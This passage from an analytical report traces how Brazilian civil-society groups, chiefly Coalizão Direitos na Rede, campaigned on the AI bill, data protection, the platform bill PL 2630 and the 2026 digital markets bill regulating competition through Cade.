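ITS Rio, which had left the coalition by August 2025, takes a position between these groups. Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026) reported that ITS Rio co-founder Sérgio Branco told a congressional advisory council in August 2026 that transparency about training data was essential. But he also warned against requirements that would discourage companies from developing models in Brazil.

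Industry had also argued in the Senate for regulation by sector. In its paper on risk, the coalition responds that the bill already leaves technical rules to sector regulators, with the ANPD coordinating those regulators. Adding new high-risk uses would require public participation and a regulatory impact analysis, and affected businesses could comment.

This system of regulators had a constitutional problem, however. Only the executive may propose laws that create administrative structures, as Barbieri Advogados' *Brazil’s AI Act* explains, and the AI bill came from a senator. In December 2025 the government therefore submitted a complementary bill, PL 6.237/2025, which gives the ANPD full regulatory powers over AI in sectors without their own regulator. Barbieri Advogados says Congress must combine the two bills before or during the Chamber's vote.

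### Waiting for the rapporteur's text

By the end of 2025 the coalition was worried that deputies might vote before anyone outside the Chamber had studied Ribeiro's changes. On 10 December it published a letter asking Ribeiro to release the text and allow time for analysis (in English in Transparência Brasil's *Open letter*, 2025). CGI.br similarly asked for time between the release of the text and the final vote.

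The coalition also complained about the hearings. The first, on 10 June 2025, included only one woman and one member of a civil society organisation, and no Black or Indigenous speakers. The coalition asked for equal or at least balanced numbers of speakers from each sector.

Forty-nine organisations signed the letter. Besides digital rights groups, they included associations of screenwriters, film editors, composers and voice actors, whom the copyright rules directly affect. The coalition signed, and Data Privacy Brasil, Idec, IRIS, IP.rec and LAPIN also signed in their own names. InternetLab did not, although it is on the membership list attached to the August letter.

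Ribeiro's text was still unfinished on 9 June 2026, when Motta ruled out a vote that week. Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, reported that Motta also said other business was blocking the agenda and that talks with the Senate, which has the final say on any changes, were continuing.

In July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that the vote would not happen until after the October elections. Ribeiro was still rapporteur in late August, during the campaign, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026).

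*Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) described the AI bill as still in the Chamber on 5 November 2026, the latest confirmed stage. By 3 December, however, deputies had passed another technology bill, on digital markets, according to the Câmara dos Deputados' *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais*.

### A separate bill for consumers

While the general AI bill waited, the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a substitute text by David Soares on 23 June 2026 that combines three bills on consumers and AI. TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026) describes its main provisions. Companies would have to tell consumers when they are dealing with AI and explain in plain language what the system is for. Consumers could ask about the criteria behind an automated decision, within the limits of trade secrecy,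 and have a person review the decision. The text also bans algorithmic discrimination and provides for audits to detect it.

This bill would give consumers some of what the coalition wants from the general bill, including human review without having to show that a system is high risk. It would also let them have their personal data deleted from the databases used to train or run AI systems. That right would not cover information in the credit system, where Idec and the coalition have asked for stronger protection. Neither group appears to have taken a public position on this bill.

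## Laws on personal data, platforms and digital markets

The coalition has also campaigned on personal data, online platforms and digital markets, with mixed results. Congress passed a data protection law in 2018 but never passed the main bill on platform content. A competition bill for digital markets passed the Chamber in December 2026 and now goes to the Senate.

### Personal data

In its founding declaration of 2016, the coalition asked Congress for a general data protection law (LGPD). It then campaigned for one under the slogan *Seus dados são você* ("your data are you"). The Chamber approved the LGPD in May 2018, with Orlando Silva as rapporteur, the Senate approved it in July, and President Michel Temer signed it in August. The law covers companies and public bodies, and anyone who processes personal data needs one of the legal grounds it lists, such as consent or a legal obligation.

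The coalition also wanted an independent authority to enforce the law. Congress had included one, but Temer vetoed that provision because the executive had not proposed the authority, a problem the AI bill later had too. In December 2018 Temer created the authority, the ANPD, by provisional measure, which takes effect at once but needs Congress to confirm it. It put the ANPD inside the president's office, so the ANPD had to supervise the government's databases while depending on the government for staff and money. The ANPD became a separate federal body only in 2022.

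The LGPD also lost a right that the coalition now wants in the AI bill. The original law let people ask for a human to review decisions made entirely by software. Temer's measure removed the reference to a human. Congress tried to restore it in 2019, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the change. Someone refused a loan by an algorithm can still ask for a review, but the review may also be automated.

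The public record shows that the coalition asked for the law and that Congress passed it, but not that the coalition's request led to its passage. The Cambridge Analytica scandal, over a consultancy's use of data from millions of Facebook users, broke in March, and the European Union's data protection regulation began to apply four days before the Chamber's vote.

Crediting individual members is even harder. InternetLab may not have joined the coalition yet, and Data Privacy Brasil opened only in the year the law passed, though Idec was a member throughout.

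### The platform bill

Orlando Silva later became the Chamber's rapporteur for PL 2630/2020, a bill by Senator Alessandro Vieira that began as a measure against disinformation. Coalizão Direitos na Rede opposed the bill at first. In June 2020 it promoted two texts published on the websites of the digital rights groups Access Now and EFF, which warned that the bill threatened free expression and privacy. The Senate's drafts would have made messaging services keep records of how messages spread. The EFF text also criticized the bill's fast-track process.

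By 20 April 2023, Coalizão Direitos na Rede was itself asking deputies to approve an urgency procedure to fast-track the bill, and then to pass it. Its *Carta Aberta* (2023), dated that day, argued that three years of debate were enough, citing 27 technical meetings in the Chamber's working group, 15 of them public hearings, with more than 150 specialists. It also pointed to the coup attempt of 8 January 2023 as proof that platforms were doing too little against disinformation and attacks on democracy.

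But the text was still changing. The government sent its own proposal of 59 articles that month and Silva presented one of 66, according to a research group at the Brasília law school IDP (2023). The earlier hearings could not have examined every provision in them. Coalizão Direitos na Rede has been less willing to accept a fast process for other legislation. Before the 2024 elections, it told the Chamber's working group on electoral reform that a short deadline did not justify rushing, and in 2025 it asked for more time on the AI bill.

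Opponents called PL 2630 the "censorship bill". They mainly feared that platforms would remove lawful posts to avoid penalties. The coalition partly shared this concern, warning in its letter that simply ordering platforms to moderate content could restrict free expression and give private companies more power over public debate. It also ruled out surveillance as a way to fight harmful behaviour.

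The coalition supported public regulation, with checks on the regulator and a role for several sectors of society. This addresses concerns about government control better than concerns about over-removal. A balanced council can stop a minister from dictating what platforms delete, but a company may still delete a doubtful post because keeping it could be expensive.

The coalition signed the letter, and Data Privacy Brasil, Idec and IRIS also signed it individually. InternetLab and ITS Rio, both coalition members at the time, did not. This doesn't prove that they disagreed with it, since IP.rec and LAPIN didn't sign individually either.

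### Why not Anatel?

In April 2023, the telecoms regulator, Anatel, put itself forward to enforce any new duties Congress gave platforms. Coalizão Direitos na Rede rejected the idea in *Órgão independente de supervisão das plataformas é essencial* (2023). The note is dated 28 August, but the coalition probably wrote it in April, because it consulted its online sources on 27 and 28 April and the note refers to an audit decision of "last 19 April".

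They gave several reasons:

- Telecoms law limits Anatel to networks and excludes the services that run over them. Anatel itself had said in an interview for a book that it had no power over content.
- New duties would distract it from extending internet access, and it might favour platforms as, in the coalition's view, it had favoured telecom operators.
- Federal auditors had found that it did not effectively track operators' investment commitments. The coalition also blamed it for a badly designed 5G auction and for undervaluing public assets held by telephone companies, at R$17 billion instead of R$121 billion.
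- It had neglected its consultative council, the main channel through which civil society could take part in its work.

The legal argument is the weakest, because Congress could have widened Anatel's powers in the same bill. Its members had also cited Anatel's experience carrying out the electoral court's orders to block sites and messaging apps. The coalition replied that an agency does not learn how to protect rights online by blocking sites on a judge's order. This distinction is reasonable, because carrying out an order requires technical control of networks, while supervising a platform means judging whether its rules and systems treat people fairly.

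The coalition wanted a new, independent body with its own budget and a multisector council that could make decisions. This proposal faced the same constitutional problem as the AI bill, because PL 2630 also came from a senator. Silva dropped the proposed supervisor from the text shortly before the planned vote.

InternetLab, ITS Rio, Idec and Data Privacy Brasil appear only in the list of the coalition's 56 members at the end of the note.

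Deputies approved urgent consideration of the bill on 25 April 2023, but Silva asked to postpone the vote on 2 May, when the bill lacked enough support. The Chamber never voted on the bill itself. In April 2024 its president, Arthur Lira, set the text aside and announced a working group to write a new one. The coalition had warned in its letter that further delay would end the debate.

### Meta and the Supreme Court

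On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and relax its rules on hateful speech. The coalition published a protest the next day in English, Spanish and Portuguese. In its title, the coalition condemned both a "regression" in Meta's moderation and attacks on the democratic regulation of the digital space, thus using Meta's decision to argue for public regulation.

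Organisations and social movements also responded to Meta's decision with a longer campaign, Internet Legal, which they launched on 15 March 2025, according to the website of DiraCom, a coalition member that works on the right to communication.

With PL 2630 abandoned, the Supreme Court changed the liability rules before Congress did. Under Article 19 of the Marco Civil, a platform was generally liable for a user's post only if it disobeyed a court order to remove it. If a victim reported a fake investment offer, for example, the platform could wait for a court order before acting.

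In June 2025 the court held this rule partly unconstitutional. For most unlawful content, a platform can now be liable if it ignores a notice. For offences against honour, such as defamation, liability still requires a court order. Platforms must also act on their own initiative against some serious content, including terrorism and child sexual abuse material, and are liable if they systemically fail to do so.

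Before the ruling, *o futuro da internet* (2024), a manifesto on the website of the software association ABES, warned that a decision without clear criteria would lead to preventive removals and private censorship. It also expressed concern about small businesses and cultural groups that depend on the internet. The court partly met the free-expression objection by keeping the old rule for defamation, where a powerful person could otherwise use notices to silence critics.

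In 2016 the coalition defended the safeguards for intermediaries, but in 2023 it asked for new responsibilities balanced by protection for free expression. The court imposed the responsibilities but could not create the independent supervisor that the coalition also wanted. As a result, if a platform removes a lawful post after a notice, its decision may go unreviewed unless the user sues.

The dispute continued into 2026, when the government issued two decrees with new rules under the Marco Civil. CGI.br added the decrees to the agenda of its meeting on 22 May at the proposal of Renata Mielli, who had read out the coalition's founding letter in 2016.

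Three days later, digital industry associations objected in *Carta Aberta* (2026). They feared excessive removals, higher costs and identical duties for companies of very different sizes. They hoped the Supreme Court would clarify its ruling when it considered the pending appeals.

### New powers over digital markets

PL 4675/2025 concerns competition rather than what people post. The government sent the bill to the Chamber in September 2025, after a consultation that drew about 300 contributions from 72 participants. Because the executive proposed it, the bill could create a new department in Cade, the competition authority, without the constitutional problem that affected the AI and platform bills.

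Under ordinary competition law, Cade investigates a company's conduct and must establish an infringement before punishing it. The bill would also let Cade act earlier, by designating a company as an "economic agent of systemic relevance" and placing special obligations on it. A new superintendence for digital markets would prepare the cases for designation and obligations. Cade's tribunal would make the final decisions, according to the Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara conclui votação do projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais*. The existing general superintendence would continue to examine mergers.

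According to the International Bar Association's *case for negotiated mechanisms in Brazil*, Cade could require a company to disclose how it ranks search results, stop favouring its own products and let users move their data elsewhere for free. Cade could also require interoperability, so that rival services can connect and exchange data. For example, if a phone's operating system blocked competing payment apps, Cade could order the system's maker to give them access without first proving an infringement.

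Coalizão Direitos na Rede described the problem behind such rules in *Combate a concentracao economica das plataformas digitais*, a study published in March 2026. It argued that a few companies, mostly American, had expanded into many sectors and gained both customers and data that help them anticipate how markets will move. For instance, a company that runs a marketplace can see every seller's figures, spot a successful product early and promote its own version. The coalition also blamed governments for policies that, in the name of innovation, had helped private companies expand.

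CGI.br welcomed the government's bill in its November 2025 *nota publica sobre a regulacao de mercados digitais*. It praised the specialised superintendence and the finance ministry's research, and called for proportionate regulation that would also support innovation and technological autonomy.

Deputies approved urgent treatment for the digital markets bill on 18 March 2026, which let it skip the thematic committees. The rapporteur, Aliel Machado, then wrote a substitute text. By July, Machado had cut the length of a designation from ten years to six and allowed a review of Cade's decisions after two years, according to MLex's *Brazil's digital markets bill advances in Congress with modifications* (2026).

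Data Privacy Brasil supported the substitute that month but objected to one article. *PL dos Mercados Digitais* (Coutinho, 2026) reported that the organisation praised a compulsory call for public input early in Cade's proceedings but warned that the new Article 47-C raised the burden of proof for designating a company. That could weaken the whole law, because Cade cannot impose special obligations on a company it has not designated. In *O Brasil precisa regular as Big Techs*, DiraCom argued more broadly that repeated changes under pressure from large technology companies threatened to strip the bill of its substance.

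### The 64 organisations and their two requests

In mid-November 2026, 64 civil society organisations endorsed the bill and asked for two changes. According to Correio do Povo's *Organizações da sociedade civil defendem PL que limita o poder das big*, they wanted to restore Cade's power to review purchases of start-ups and to make an advisory council compulsory.

The first request concerns companies that buy small firms that could become rivals. Merger rules usually depend on turnover, so buying a start-up with few sales may not trigger a review. By the time the harm to competition is visible, the buyer has absorbed the start-up. The council would give outside specialists a regular part in Cade's work, and making the council compulsory would stop a future government from leaving it unused.

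The 64 organisations that endorsed the digital markets bill outnumbered the 53 on the coalition's member list of August 2025, so the endorsement was probably wider than the coalition. It can't be treated as a coalition position or as InternetLab's. The signatories still requested changes to the bill's text. Melo (2026), in *Organizações lançam carta defendendo projeto que regula mercados digitais*, reported on 12 November that the president's communications office had called a meeting with companies and social organisations to coordinate support for the bill.

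The bill that deputies passed on 3 December creates an advisory council with members from academia and non-governmental organisations. The organisations had asked for the council to be compulsory and for a new power over purchases of start-ups. Neither change appears in the Chamber's official account, so it is unclear whether the bill includes them.

### The case against the bill

Opponents called the bill "censorship 2.0", reusing language from the fight over PL 2630, Melo reported. In an open letter with 78 signatures, a group of jurists and economists also warned of abusive intervention by Cade, as Macia reported in *Juristas e economistas criticam PL das big techs e alertam para risco* (2026). In Congress, the farm, public security and evangelical caucuses lined up against the bill, according to Gullino's *O alinhamento das bancadas do agro, segurança pública e evangélicos contra PL*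 (2026).

Machado responded to the speech objection on 23 November. The revised text barred Cade from imposing obligations that violate users' free expression, including obligations on content moderation. It also removed an explicit power to order the "technological redesign" of platforms.

The next day, Desideri (2026), in *Mudanças no PL das Big Techs são insuficientes, diz Instituto Sivis*, reported that the think tank Instituto Sivis welcomed these changes but still recommended rejecting the bill. The institute mainly objected that Cade could impose obligations on a company that had broken no rule, and that the list of possible obligations was open, so a company could not know in advance everything Cade might demand.

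The bill's purpose is to let Cade act before an infringement, so removing that power would leave little of the bill. The open list is a more serious problem. It lets Cade respond to practices that Congress did not foresee, but it makes the law less predictable, and a closed list would still have allowed Cade to act early.

Sivis also argued that the bill could reach retailers and banks, because the revenue threshold of R$5 billion in Brazil counts a group's whole business. A supermarket chain with a shopping app could exceed the threshold mostly through sales in its shops. But revenue alone would not be enough for designation, and Sivis welcomed the stricter criteria added in November. Andrade (2026), in *Câmara aprova projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais*, reported that practically all the big technology companies could qualify.

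Another objection, from Sivis, was that the Brazilian bill did not require Cade to assess side effects on consumers and small businesses before acting. Sivis said that a similar European rule had changed Google's results page and reduced direct traffic to independent hotels. This is a good reason to add an assessment requirement to the bill, but a weak reason to reject it.

Sivis also criticised the lack of a budget for the new superintendence and said the bill should have gone through the committees. The coalition had made a similar complaint about the AI bill in 2025.

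Deputies rejected several amendments that would have narrowed Cade's powers:

- Bia Kicis wanted designation only after Cade had issued a final decision against the company for a competition offence.
- Gilberto Nascimento wanted it to cover only the company under investigation and not its whole group.
- Lucas Redecker wanted Congress to have the last word on each designation.
- Adriana Ventura wanted a closed list of obligations.

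They also rejected a proposal from the left-wing party Psol to bar companies from charging for interoperability ordered by Cade. A small payment service might therefore win the right to connect to a large platform but be unable to afford the fee.

The 64 organisations can now take their requests to the Senate. Because this bill began in the Chamber, deputies will have the final say on any changes senators make, whereas senators will have the final say on deputies' changes to the AI bill.
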